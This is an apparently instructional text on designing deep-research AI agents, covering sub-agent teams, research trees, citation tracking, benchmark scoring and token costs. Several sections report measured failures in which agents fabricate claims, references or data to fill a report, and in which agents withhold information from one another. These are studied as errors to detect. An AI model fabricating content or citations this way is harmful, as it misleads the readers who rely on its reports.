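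Harrison Chase of LangChain replied a few days later that parallel agents handle reading better than writing. Two sub-agents editing the same program can damage each other's work, a risk that doesn't arise when they read different pages. Anthropic's post largely agrees. It says parallel agents are a poor fit for tasks where they need the same context or depend heavily on each other, such as most coding. Yan made a similar exception, noting that Claude Code's sub-agents usually answered a question and left the code to the main agent.

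Sub-agents still have to make some decisions that their briefs don't cover. On the broad question, one sub-agent might include a director who has announced a departure but not yet left, while another leaves such people out. One might use last year's annual report and another the company's current website. Each list would look reasonable, but the combined table would follow no single rule. The manager can prevent this by defining "director" and choosing a cut-off date in advance, then including both in every brief. Some distinctions only emerge during the search, so the manager should also ask sub-agents to report doubtful cases instead of resolving them.

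Cognition later built its own search sub-agent. Its SWE-grep models, released in October 2025, search a code base with several tool calls at once and return the relevant files and lines to the main agent. The main agent still writes all the code, so this fits Yan's original argument.

### What Anthropic has changed since 2025

Anthropic's advice has become more cautious. It published *Building multi-agent systems* in January 2026 and *Multi-agent coordination patterns* in April. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* reports that some teams choose a design because it sounds sophisticated, and advises starting with the simplest one that could work.

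In October Anthropic went further with *Building agents* (2026), a guide to moving the work of sub-agents back into the main loop. Cornelißen (2026) summarises it for German readers in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*. The guide recommends a single agent that loads instructions and tools only when it needs them. In Anthropic's customer projects, this often worked better than either one huge prompt or a team of sub-agents, and one unnamed customer measured about twice the speed. One problem with the teams was that every handover between agents is a summary and loses details, which is close to Yan's objection.

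In that guide, Cornelißen describes companies with one sub-agent for invoices, another for shipping and a third for returns, often built by separate departments. A single customer's problem may involve all three, so dividing the work by department splits up context that belongs together. Researching the boards of 65 companies doesn't have that problem, so the guide is weaker evidence against dividing that work among sub-agents.

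Anthropic has also kept building larger teams. In Claude Code's agent teams, which are off by default, members can message each other directly, according to Anthropic's documentation. A sub-agent that found a press release relevant to another agent's company could pass it on. The benefit depends on members limiting their messages, since the early Research agents distracted each other with too many updates. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic described a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents worked from a shared database, and they had an advantage over agents searching the web because a computer can check each part of a proof.

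### Finding the faults in a log

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types. They worked out the types from 150 runs and applied them to more than 1,600 runs of seven systems. A little over 40% of the failures came from the design of the system, such as when agents ignored the task's requirements, repeated steps or didn't stop when they should have. Roughly a third arose between agents, for example when one failed to ask for clarification or withheld information. The rest were failures to check the work properly. Most of the tasks were in programming and mathematics, so the shares may differ for web research.

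Several of these faults are easy to see in a log of the whole run. The invented log below covers the first round of work on the broad question, when the manager meant to assign companies 1 to 25.

| Sub-agent | Companies in its brief | Searches | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–5 | 6 | 4 minutes |
| B | 6–10 | 5 | 4 minutes |
| C | 10–14 | 6 | 4 minutes |
| D | 16–20 | 5 | 4 minutes |
| E | 21–25 | 41 | 14 minutes |

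Sub-agents B and C both have company 10, and no sub-agent has company 15. The overlap wastes a search or two, but the gap causes an error in the answer, because all five sub-agents will still report that they have finished. Code can catch both faults before the round starts by comparing the briefs with the list.

Overlap is harder to detect when the parts are topics instead of numbered companies. The harness can compare queries across sub-agents, and a cluster of near-identical ones, as in the semiconductor case, shows that the briefs didn't separate the work. Another tianpan.co (2026) post, on parallel pipelines, warns that removing duplicate findings afterwards can merge results that differ in an important detail or miss a conflict that someone needs to resolve. For example, two entries for Northgate's board might look like duplicates even though only one includes Maria Lopez.

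Sub-agent E held up the other four for ten minutes. Their logs look normal because each one ends when its sub-agent finishes. According to tianpan.co, the waiting time appears only in the record of the whole run, so the harness should log when each sub-agent starts and ends, and when the manager resumes. E's 41 searches suggest that it was looking for something it couldn't find. A time limit that makes a sub-agent return partial findings would have ended the wait sooner.

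The same post describes how errors can stay hidden. In a sequence, a failure at the second step can stop the job, but in a parallel round the other branches keep running and the failure shows up only when the manager collects the results. The manager then has to decide what to do with an incomplete set. The findings need to show whether a sub-agent searched and found nothing or its search tool failed, because only a tool failure justifies sending the same brief again.

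Users complained that Anthropic's agents missed obvious information. The developers couldn't tell whether the cause was a bad query, a poor source or a broken tool until they recorded each run in full.

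## Splitting a question into a research tree

In a research tree, code rather than a manager determines whether another round of searching starts. The user sets a breadth and a depth before the search begins, and the code normally keeps searching until it reaches those limits.

The best-known example is dzhng/deep-research, an open-source program by David Zhang. Jannik (2025), in *The Agent Deep Dive*, puts it at under 500 lines of code. It uses OpenAI's o3-mini for the writing and reading and a service called Firecrawl for the searches. The program asks the user up to three questions to clarify the request, then works as follows:

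```
function research(question, breadth, depth, learnings):
    queries = model writes up to `breadth` queries, each with a goal,
              from question + learnings

    for each query, in parallel:
        pages = search(query)
        new, follow_ups = model reads pages
        found = learnings + new

        if depth > 1:
            next_question = query.goal + follow_ups
            found = research(next_question, ceil(breadth / 2),
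                             depth - 1, found)

    return everything found in all branches, minus exact duplicates
```

A "learning" is a short note with names, dates and figures, and the model writes at most three per query. The function calls itself once for each query and passes on all of that query's follow-up questions together. When every branch has finished, the model writes the report from the combined learnings in one final call.

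Glama hosts the code of a modified version that shrinks the tree by the same rule. Each level has half the breadth of the one above, rounded up, and the remaining depth falls by one. The recursion stops when the depth reaches zero. This version also rates each source's reliability and accepts a token budget. Once the budget runs out, queries that haven't started return nothing.

Jannik recorded a run with a breadth of 4 and a depth of 2. The question was why ChatGPT's speech recognition was so much better than its competitors' when Whisper, OpenAI's speech model, was free. The run took about three and a half minutes, cost roughly $0.71 and produced a 12,000-character report. OpenAI's Deep Research took about six minutes on the same question and wrote 87,000 characters. Jannik didn't score the answers for accuracy.

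### Counting the queries

If *b*₁ is the breadth at the first level, *b*₂ at the second and so on, a tree with *n* levels runs at most this many queries:

*Q* = *b*₁ + *b*₁ · *b*₂ + … + *b*₁ · *b*₂ · … · *b*ₙ

The rule for shrinking the breadth makes a large difference. The table starts with a breadth of 4 in each case.

| Rule | Queries at depth 3 | Total | Total at depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant breadth | 4 + 16 + 64 | 84 | 1,364 |
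| Halve, round up (Zhang) | 4 + 8 + 8 | 20 | 36 |
| Halve, never below 2 (GPT Researcher) | 4 + 8 + 16 | 28 | 124 |

Under Zhang's rule, the breadth soon falls to 1 and stays there, so each further level adds only eight queries, whereas the number of queries keeps doubling under GPT Researcher's rule.

The number of model calls is just as easy to calculate. In Zhang's tree with a depth of 3, the model writes queries 13 times, once at the top and once below each of the first 12 queries. It reads results 20 times and writes one report, for a total of 34 calls. These are upper limits, since the prompt lets the model write fewer queries if the question is clear. A developer can estimate the maximum cost before the run starts, which is much harder with a manager that may start another round.

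But the user has to choose the depth before anyone knows how hard the question is. The chained question needs a depth of 2, because only the first level's results contain the father's name. At a breadth of 4, the tree can run 12 queries when two would be enough. The four first-level queries might be four wordings of the same search, and each one that finds Alexander Montgomerie starts a separate search for his mother.

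The broad question needs one search for the list of companies, then 65 for their boards, but Zhang's tree allows fewer searches per branch at each level down. A breadth of 65 at the top would allow enough searches, but with a depth of 2 the second level could add 65 × 33, or 2,145, more. A manager can avoid these extra searches by stopping when the table is full.

### What one branch misses from another

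Learnings pass down the tree from a query to the searches that follow from it. While two branches from the same level are running, neither receives the other's results, and the code combines their results only when both have finished.

The branches can therefore repeat each other's work. The version on Glama keeps a list of visited URLs but doesn't use it to skip pages, so several branches may fetch and read the same page. It removes a repeated learning only if the wording is identical, so "Alexander was the son of Margaret Montgomerie" and "Margaret Montgomerie was Alexander's mother" would both go to the model that writes the report.

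A late finding can't redirect an earlier branch either. Suppose one branch finds that Northgate, the invented software company, changed its name in June. Another branch that is searching for its directors under the old name will keep using that name down to the full depth. A manager would have the new name by the end of the round and could put it in the next brief.

The search can also drift away from the question. Zhang's program passes the previous query's goal and the follow-up questions to the next level, but not the user's original question. If a page about Hugh Montgomerie has a lot about the family's castle, some of the follow-up questions may be about the castle, and the next level will research it. Adding the original question to every level's prompt would be a simple fix, and it might also help the model recognise a branch that has nothing left to find. In the version on Glama,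 the model can end such a branch early by returning no queries.

Drift also affects the report, because the final prompt asks the model to include all the learnings. A branch that went off topic therefore makes the report longer as well as making the run more expensive.

### GPT Researcher

GPT Researcher, another open-source project, added a tree mode in February 2025. Its *Introducing Deep Research* shows much the same recursive code, except that the breadth never drops below 2. By default, the tree has a breadth of 4 and a depth of 2, which allows 12 queries. The documented limit is four operations at a time. A run takes around five minutes and costs about $0.40 with o3-mini.

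If a query fails, GPT Researcher skips it and continues with the other branches. One broken page therefore doesn't end the run, but it can leave a gap in the report that the reader can't notice. The program also trims the collected material to a word limit before writing, so some findings from a large tree may never reach the report.

The July 2026 version of GPT Researcher uses a general agent harness for planning and delegation, which makes its design closer to a manager with sub-agents.

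### Whether a deeper tree writes a better report

*DeepResearchEco* (D'Souza, Sander and Aioanei, 2025) tested the recursive method on 49 research questions from ecologists. It set the breadth and the depth to either 1 or 4 and searched a database of scientific papers, which returned titles and abstracts. Raising the depth from 1 to 4 increased the average number of sources per report from 18.9 to 111.1. Raising the breadth from 1 to 4 increased it from 19.2 to 110.8.

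Each of these averages mixes small and large trees. Together with the paper's maximum reported increase of 21-fold, they imply about 9 sources for a single query, 29 when only one setting was 4, and 193 when both were. If the breadth was rounded up as in Zhang's code, the largest tree ran up to 28 queries. At 9 sources each, those queries would have found more than 250 papers if none were repeated, so perhaps a quarter of the results were repeats.

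The quality scores changed much less. The score for depth of analysis rose from 0.494 to 0.500, and with greater breadth the number of world regions covered per report rose from 3.7 to 4.9. These scores are crude, since they mostly count terms such as "nutrient cycling" and "because". D'Souza and colleagues point out that the deeper reports contained more than three times as many multi-step causal explanations. One report from a shallow tree stated that less intensive farming reduced grassland yields, while a deeper one explained how removing nutrients lets slow-growing plants compete.

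The number of sources is also a weak measure, because the report ends with a list of every address the program retrieved, whether or not the text uses it. Each query produces at most three learnings, so 28 queries produce at most 84, and many of the 193 papers may have contributed little or nothing.

### Dependency graphs

A dependency graph avoids some of the wasted searches by recording which sub-questions need the answers to others. Each sub-question is a node, and an arrow between two nodes means the second must wait for the first. Nodes that don't depend on each other can run at the same time. The graph for the chained question has two nodes and one arrow. In the graph for the broad question, one node for the list of companies has arrows to 65 nodes for the boards.

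A planner that draws the whole graph at the start has to guess what the early searches will find. *DAGent* (2026) instead adds nodes in batches, based on the results of finished nodes. If a result is "uncertain" or "not found", it adds a node to check the result or search elsewhere, with a limit of three attempts per line of inquiry. Each new node receives the conclusions it depends on, but not the full search record. For the broad question, the system could create all 65 board searches once it had the list, whereas Zhang's halving rule would prevent this.

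*Efficient Tree-Structured Deep Research with Adaptive Resource Allocation* describes ParallelResearch, a system that changes the research tree as it runs. It matches the amount of work to the question's complexity and cuts redundant branches to free resources for others. In tests on two benchmarks, it produced reports of comparable quality up to five times as fast.

### Choosing which branch to continue

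Zhang's program normally expands every branch to the same depth, even if the searches on that branch have found nothing useful. In *TreeSeeker* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the model chooses one of three operations for each sub-question in every round. It can exploit a promising branch by searching further along it, explore an uncertain alternative, or prune a branch and return to an earlier point.

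The model rates each operation as low, medium or high on three measures, which count as 0, 1 and 2. Value *V* is the progress it expects, uncertainty *U* is how much it might learn, and risk *R* is the chance of wasting effort on a misleading lead. The system picks the operation with the highest score:

score = *V* + *U* − *R*

Suppose a branch has found a reliable list of a company's directors. Continuing that branch might have high value, low uncertainty and medium risk, for a score of 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. Looking for a recent press release that could contradict the list might have medium value, high uncertainty and low risk, for a score of 1 + 2 − 0 = 3, so the system would do that next. The method adapts upper confidence bound, an older rule for choosing between options that gives extra credit to those that haven't been tested much.

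When the system prunes a branch, it keeps a short note on why the branch failed. In one of the paper's examples, a search about Chinese regions, the system kept mixing up prefectures and counties, which are different levels of government. It cut that branch, recorded the mistake and went back to the point before it.

TreeSeeker scored 56.3 on xbench-DeepSearch. It lost 4.3 points without the scores for value, uncertainty and risk, and 8.3 without the ability to branch and return. Returning from a bad lead therefore seems to matter more than the exact scoring formula. On a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions, it scored 47.0, the best of the open-source systems compared, though the standard error for a sample of that size is about 5 points.

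*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) argues against scoring branches one by one, because a branch's usefulness depends on what the others have found and a score doesn't tell the agent what to do there. In this system, one model alternates between two roles. As "Reflection", it reads the question and a short summary of every saved point in the tree, picks one point and writes an instruction. As "Execution", it receives that instruction and the summaries along the path to the chosen point, searches, and either saves a new point or proposes an answer. Reflection then accepts the answer or resumes from another point.

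If a search about one candidate turns up a fact that supports another, Reflection lets the agent return to the second candidate, even if it dismissed that candidate earlier. The research takes longer, though, because the branches run one after another.

Li and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model to use each of three arrangements and tested it on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions. All three had the same limit of 32,768 tokens in context at a time.

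| Arrangement | Correct | Correct at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Single loop | 41.5% | 56.0% |
| Context folding (FoldAgent) | 42.8% | 55.3% |
| TreeFlex | 48.8% | 66.0% |

TreeFlex scored 6 points higher than FoldAgent, which can also open side branches but can't later resume one from a saved point. This comparison is more useful than the one with the single loop, because the single loop had to keep its whole history within the small context.

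### Nested sub-agents

Sub-agents that can start their own sub-agents also form a tree, but a model decides at each point whether to divide the work further. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, only the main agent could start sub-agents until version 2.1.172. That release, on 10 June 2026, allowed up to five levels of sub-agents, according to JessYT's *Claude Code Subagents Can Now Spawn Their Own Subagents*.

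The default limit has since dropped to three. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that the harness withholds the delegation tool from ordinary sub-agents at the lowest level, so they must do the work themselves. Users can change the limit or turn nesting off. Anthropic recommends nesting for delegated tasks that split into parallel parts, such as a review in which the reviewer starts a separate checker for each problem it finds.

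On the broad question, a sub-agent assigned five companies might find that two have just merged and that their new board is in dispute. It could hand that problem to another sub-agent and finish the other companies itself. Zhang's tree would have searched all five to the same depth. But each extra level adds another summary that can lose details.

The size of such a tree is hard to predict. If every agent started five others, three levels would contain 155 sub-agents and five levels 3,905. Claude Code allows 20 sub-agents to run at once by default but sets no limit on the total. OpenClaw, another agent harness, allows five levels by default, with at most five active sub-agents under each agent and eight running overall. These limits slow a run that keeps delegating but don't stop it, so a developer who wants a predictable cost also needs a limit on total tokens or total sub-agents.

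## Writing the report and attaching citations

Contradictions between findings can stay unresolved during the search, but the agent writing the report has to take a position on each one. It also has to put the findings in one order and use consistent terms, so it needs to see most of the evidence at once. A sub-agent checking one company's board, by contrast, only needs the pages about that company.

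An agent can also find the right evidence and still write a bad report. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) examines 20 randomly chosen logs of agents that had to draw conclusions from medical studies. Agents made errors in combining the evidence in 18 logs and errors in finding or choosing studies in 6. So in at least 12 logs, the agent combined the evidence incorrectly without any recorded error in finding or choosing studies.

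### Four ways to write it

| Procedure | What the writer has in its context | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The searching agent writes at the end | Whatever remains of its search | No handover | Dead ends take up space, and sources may be gone |
| A separate writer receives all findings | The request and the findings | A clean context and one consistent text | The writer can't fill gaps |
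| Several agents write sections in parallel | Material for one section | Speed | Repetition and contradictions |
| An agent revises a draft as evidence arrives | The draft and the latest results | The draft shows what is missing | Early mistakes stay in the text |

The first procedure is the obvious choice for the chained question, where the whole answer is one sentence. When writing a long report, the agent may no longer have the addresses of the sources it needs to cite. In Xu and colleagues' tests, reports by the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 8.3 supported citations when the model simply had access to search, but 1.4 when it ran in a ReAct loop. The two setups may have presented sources to the model differently, so the long loop isn't necessarily the whole cause.

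A separate writer starts without the dead ends from the search in its context, but it can't look anything up. If the findings have a gap, it has to say so or fill the gap from memory. One remedy is to let the writer send the manager a list of missing items before it starts writing. Another is to let the writer read the stored evidence. In FS-Researcher (Du et al.), one agent builds a store of files and another writes the report from it, which also helps when the evidence is too long for one context window.

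### LangChain's Open Deep Research

LangChain's Open Deep Research, which is unrelated to Hugging Face's system of the same name, had two versions in June 2025. In the slower version, a model planned the sections, the user approved the plan, and the program then researched and wrote the sections one by one. In the faster version, a manager gave each section to a sub-agent, which researched and wrote it. The sub-agents worked in parallel, so a report took little longer than its slowest section.

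LangChain said the resulting sections didn't fit together because the agents writing them were poorly coordinated, and compared this to Yan's objection to parallel sub-agents.

An example report in the repository, on obesity among young Americans, has this fault. Three of its sections each report, as if for the first time, that the built environment explains 72–90% of the variation in obesity, and all three list income, insurance and housing as factors. Either version could have produced this report, since both wrote section by section.

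In July 2025 LangChain described a new design that separates research from writing:

1. A model asks the user for any missing context and condenses the conversation into a research brief.
2. A manager delegates sub-topics to sub-agents, which can still work in parallel. Each one finishes with an extra model call that turns its raw results into a cited answer, without the failed tool calls and irrelevant pages.
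3. When the manager judges the findings sufficient, a single model call receives the brief and all the findings and writes the whole report.

The new design is somewhat slower because the writing can't start until the last sub-agent has finished. The findings also have to fit into one context, and the report has to fit into one model output. LangChain gave no scores for the old and new versions, so the argument for the change is based on the developers' experience.

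Parallel writing should still work when the sections are independent. A set of 65 company profiles with the same fixed headings needs little coordination, and code can put them in order. The introduction and any comparison between companies would need a writer with all the profiles in its context.

### Outlines and running drafts

An outline can reduce the coordination problem because it sets in advance what each section will cover. STORM, an academic system from 2024 that writes Wikipedia-like articles, researches a topic from several perspectives, turns the results into an outline and writes each section from the sources that match its heading. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), STORM reached about 85% on both citation recall and citation precision. Recall is the share of statements that their citations support,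 and precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support.

*MuninAI* (2026), a framework that research groups run on their own computers, stores its plan as a list of sub-questions, each with an identifier, a status, notes and references to the evidence. An earlier version had no explicit plan, and the model made long, repetitive sequences of tool calls. The program can now find the notes for a sub-question by its identifier, without another search that might miss some of them. If papers give different values, the text has to show the disagreement instead of averaging the values. A run takes about 35 model calls.

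Test-Time Diffusion Deep Researcher, which Google researchers introduced in 2025, starts writing much earlier. It produces a rough draft, uses it to decide what to search for, revises it with the result, and repeats the search and revision. The name comes from diffusion image generators, which start with random noise and remove it step by step. On the broad question, the draft would be a table with many empty or doubtful cells, and each search would fill in or correct a few of them.

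With this approach, a wrong statement in the draft can influence everything that follows. *IterSynth* (2026) describes this problem in a search agent that keeps a running summary. When sources conflicted, the agent sometimes based the summary on one that looked authoritative but was wrong, and then misread correct evidence in later rounds.

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in commercial products, which used far fewer of the passages they retrieved late in a run, even when those passages were more relevant. An agent should therefore mark every statement in its draft that still comes from the model's memory, so that it doesn't treat the statement as established when it revises the draft.

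### Keeping the source with the claim

A claim passes through at least three texts (the web page, the sub-agent's findings and the report), and its source must stay attached throughout. The safest method is for the harness to save every page it opens under a permanent identifier, such as P17. The sub-agent then returns each claim with the page's identifier and the sentence that supports it, much as SearchSwarm requires. The writer puts the identifier after the claim, and code converts it into a numbered citation with the page's URL.

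The writer cites sources by identifier and never has to type an address, so it can't invent one. Code can also reject any identifier that isn't in the log. Without permanent identifiers, 13 sub-agents might each call their first source "[1]", and a careless merge would attach Northgate's press release to a claim about another company's board.

But a real source may not support the claim it's cited for. STORM's remaining citation errors were mainly inaccurate paraphrases and connections that the sources didn't make, and rarely invented sources. A program that only checks whether the link works would miss both main types of error.

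### One number through two summaries

Suppose a report on board sizes includes Northgate, the invented software company. The table follows one number from the press release to the report.

| Text | Wording | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Press release | Maria Lopez left on 3 March. The board now has nine directors and expects to appoint a tenth by June. | |
| Findings | Northgate has had nine directors since Lopez left on 3 March. [P17] | The tenth director expected by June |
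| Report | Northgate has nine directors. [P17] | The date |

If the user reads the report in September, the number may well be wrong. Neither summary misstates the press release, and a citation checker would approve both. After the first round, the writer could still have given the figure's date, but it had no information that an appointment was due.

Xu and colleagues measure this kind of loss by having a model list the separate pieces of information before and after a change of context. If *I* is the set before and *Ĩ* the set after, the loss is:

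*L* = 1 − |*I* ∩ *Ĩ*| / |*I*|

The press release contains four pieces: the nine directors, the departure, its date and the expected appointment. The findings keep three of them, a loss of 25%, and the report keeps one of those three, a loss of 67%. The formula weights every piece equally, even though dropping the date does harm here and dropping Lopez's name does not.

A qualifier can also change when a claim is repeated within a report. In the body of LangChain's example report, the built environment alone explains 72–90% of the variation in obesity. The introduction shortens this to "up to 90%" and adds socioeconomic conditions to the explanation. Another section opens with the claim that disadvantaged neighbourhoods have obesity rates up to 90% higher than affluent ones. Nothing else in that section supports this claim, so the writer probably reused the 90% with a new meaning.

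A summary can also keep two correct facts but lose the connection between them. *IterSynth* reports wrong answers on GAIA where this happened. On the chained question, this would mean recording the names Alexander and Margaret Montgomerie without noting that she was his mother.

Findings are less likely to lose such details if they have fixed fields for them:

```
claim:     Northgate has nine directors
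as of:     3 March
qualifier: tenth director expected by June
source:    P17
```

The writer can still leave the date out, but code can compare the report with the fields and flag the omission.

### What a citation pass can repair

Some systems add or correct citations after the report is finished. Anthropic's Research system uses a separate agent for this, which receives the report and the saved pages and looks for a passage that supports each claim. It can cite a claim correctly only if such a passage exists.

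Zhan and colleagues distinguished misattributed claims from fabricated ones in a test of six products. They split the agents' summaries and reports into single claims and checked each cited claim against its source. If that source didn't support the claim, they checked every other document the agent had retrieved. They counted the claim as misattributed if another document supported it and as fabricated if none did.

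| System | Fabricated | Misattributed | Misattributed, as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 34% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 45% |
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 50% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 56% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 67% |

The last column shows roughly the most that a perfect citation pass could fix by changing only the source. Such a pass would have corrected two thirds of the unsupported claims from Salesforce's open-source agent but only one third of those from OpenAI's. The rates would be lower on ordinary requests, because Zhan and colleagues deliberately chose 100 tasks that tend to produce such errors.

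If a claim is fabricated, the citation agent can delete it, mark it as unconfirmed or ask for another search. It shouldn't attach the page that looks most similar, because that would make the claim look well supported. It also can't restore evidence that the writer left out or notice that a cited page is out of date, unless its instructions include these checks.

The agent that checks the claims also makes mistakes. Zhan and colleagues' checker was right on 95.2% of the claims in Fever, a fact-checking test, but on 87.3% in a test of scientific claims. At 87.3%, it would misjudge about 13 of every 100 claims in a scientific report.

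Checking only at the end can also be too late, because the agent may already have based several searches on a false claim, and a new citation won't change those searches. In the runs by OpenAI's and Gemini's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors occurred in the first third of the run.

### How benchmarks grade long reports

The quality score on DeepResearch Bench comes from a judge model, which first writes detailed criteria for each task. It weights them to suit the task and applies them to both the agent's report and the reference report. If the agent's report gets *T* points and the reference *R*, the final score is:

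score = 100 · *T* / (*T* + *R*)

A score of 50 therefore means the report is as good as the reference. If the judge gives the report 7 points and the reference 8, the score is 46.7, so quite different systems can score within a few points of each other.

For the separate citation check, a model extracts each factual statement with the web address it cites and removes duplicates. The program then fetches the page, and a model decides whether the page supports the statement. This gives the share of citations that are correct and the average number of supported citations per report. The table shows some of the results that Xu and colleagues list.

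| System | Quality | Correct citations | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research (2.5 Pro) | 48.2 | 85.7% | 27.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.2 | 65.3% | 34.2 |
| LangChain's Open Deep Research | 43.9 | 53.5% | 31.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 42.3 | 89.5% | 10.4 |

Of the four, Claude had the most accurate citations but the lowest quality score. It also cited far less than the others. An agent can raise its citation accuracy by citing only the easiest claims, so a developer needs both the accuracy and the number of citations to detect this.

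*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research wrote the reference reports. The quality score therefore measures how a report compares with Gemini's, and a judge might favour reports that resemble Gemini's. By April 2026 the second-place system on the public leaderboard had scored 56.09, so the reference was no longer a high standard.

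Zhang and colleagues at the phone maker OPPO also had experts rewrite the 100 tasks with more detailed requirements and added 419 checklist items. Tongyi's model had the lowest quality score of the 13 entries, 30.1, but it met 67.5% of the checklist items, compared with 63.0% for Gemini, so a developer could choose a different system depending on which score they used.

The judge can also change. Google planned to withdraw Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2026, so Du and colleagues tested three replacements against human ratings of 200 reports. GPT-5.5 agreed best with the human raters, scoring 71.82, while the raters' agreement with one another scored 68.78. That is a good result for a model grader, but the raters' score also shows how often informed people disagree about a report. Du and colleagues put results from the old and new judges on separate leaderboards because the scores aren't comparable.

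*DRACO* (2026) compares a range of benchmarks for open-ended research, all of which use model judges, so switching benchmarks doesn't avoid the problem. More specific questions reduce the influence of the judge's preferences. *DeepResearch Bench II* (February 2026) replaces the broad criteria with 9,430 yes-or-no items drawn from expert-written articles.

### Where the reports go wrong

The OPPO team also sorted the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 types. Models proposed the types, experts refined them, and the team grouped them by stage.

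| Stage | Share of failures | Largest type at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 28.1% | Shallow analysis, 11.1% |
| Retrieval | 33.1% | Too little outside information, 16.3% |
| Writing | 38.8% | Fabricated content, 19.0% |

These are shares of all recorded failures, not of reports, and one report can contain several failures. Fabrication was the most common type overall. The agents invented methods, terms or references, and readers can easily miss these errors because they sound professional.

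Better searching could prevent some of the failures that the table lists under writing. The OPPO team found that fabrication tended to occur together with too little outside information, and a model that has to write a section without evidence may make something up.

Different systems also fail in different ways. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran two frameworks on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench and had GPT-5 classify the errors. A report could have more than one error.

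| Result, out of 100 reports | open-deep-research with GPT-5 | step-deep-research with Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 44 | 13 |
| Drifted from the request | 51 | 7 |
| Contained unsupported content | 25 | 80 |
| Ignored a conflict or relied too much on one source | 10 | 23 |

The frameworks ran different models, so the table can't show whether the model or the framework caused the difference. GPT-5 also judged some of its own reports and may have scored them too high.

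The two main faults need different corrections. Drift includes ignoring the user's constraints and format, so the writer should receive the original request again just before it starts, and a final check should compare the report with each requirement. Yu and colleagues suspect that step-deep-research invented data to fill the report's expected structure, so the writer's instructions should allow it to put only "no reliable figure found" under a heading.

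## Working out tokens, money and time

Because the model rereads its whole context at every step, the developer pays for the same tokens many times. Suppose the instructions, tool descriptions and question take up *P* tokens and each step adds *g* tokens of thought, tool call and result. The first call reads *P* tokens, the second *P* + *g*, and the last of *k* calls *P* + (*k* − 1)*g*. The total input is:

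*T* = *kP* + *gk*(*k* − 1)/2

With *P* = 3,000, *g* = 4,000 and *k* = 40, the agent processes 120,000 + 3,120,000 tokens, or 3.24 million, although its context never exceeds 159,000. Because the second term grows roughly with the square of *k*, a search with twice as many steps processes almost four times as many tokens. A research tree's input grows in proportion to the number of queries, because each call processes only its own batch of pages.

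Text that enters the context early costs the most, because every later call processes it again. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, an average web page has about 2,500 tokens and a research paper PDF about 125,000. If the agent opened such a paper in step 5, the 35 remaining calls would process an extra 4.4 million tokens, more than the rest of the run.

### Four short searches or one long one

If a manager divides the 40 steps equally among four sub-agents, each takes ten steps and processes 210,000 tokens, for a combined 840,000. The manager takes two turns. It reads 3,000 tokens before writing four 500-token briefs, and 9,000 after the four sub-agents return 1,000 tokens of findings each. That adds 12,000 tokens, for a total of about 0.85 million, roughly a quarter of what the single loop processed.

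The saving depends on the sub-agents stopping after ten steps. If each one searches for 40 steps, as the single agent did, the total rises to about 13 million tokens. Delegation can make each search cheaper but the whole run four times as expensive. That is close to the ratio between multi-agent systems and single agents in Anthropic's 2025 figures. As a rule of thumb, *m* sub-agents process as many tokens as one loop of *k* steps when each takes *k*/√*m* steps. For four sub-agents and a 40-step loop, that is 20 steps each.

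Compaction gives a single agent most of the same saving. If the agent writes a 2,000-token summary after every ten steps, it processes about 1.03 million tokens, including the three extra calls for the summaries.

### What caching changes

If a prompt begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse its stored computation for that part and charge less for it. *Silent and Costly* (2026) puts the reduced price at roughly a tenth of the normal one. Agent loops benefit from this discount because each prompt is the previous one with something added at the end.

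In the 40-step loop, the model reads 159,000 new tokens and 3.08 million repeated ones. At a tenth of the price, the repeats cost as much as 308,000 new tokens, so the whole run costs the equivalent of 0.47 million tokens at full price. The manager and its four ten-step sub-agents cost the equivalent of 0.23 million. The single loop therefore costs twice as much as delegation, compared with nearly four times as much without the discount.

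*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of caching on research tasks from DeepResearch Bench, with 40 sessions for each model and caching method. The best method for each model cut costs by 41% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 81% (GPT-5.2). Time to the first token of a reply fell by only 6% to 31%, so caching does little to shorten a run.

They recommend caching only the stable instructions at the start of the prompt, because caching search results as well slowed GPT-4o's first token by 8.8%. But their instructions were 10,000 tokens long, longer than the conversations that followed. In the 40-step loop, the opening 3,000 tokens account for less than 4% of the repeated text, so a developer who didn't also cache the history of a long search like this would lose nearly all of the saving.

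Caching stops at the first difference between two prompts. A timestamp at the top of the instructions makes everything after it count as new, as does a change to the tool descriptions if they come first in the prompt. Context management also reduces how much of the prompt can be cached. When a harness hides the oldest visible result in every round, the few results after it are charged at full price each time. Compaction changes almost the whole prompt, but only when it runs.

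Caches also expire. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes after its last use, so if a manager waits 14 minutes for a slow sub-agent, the manager's context will be billed at full price again. The extra cost is small if the context is only a few thousand tokens long.

### Prices at the end of 2026

The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens, from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and general price list, and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

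| Model | Input | Writing to the cache | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
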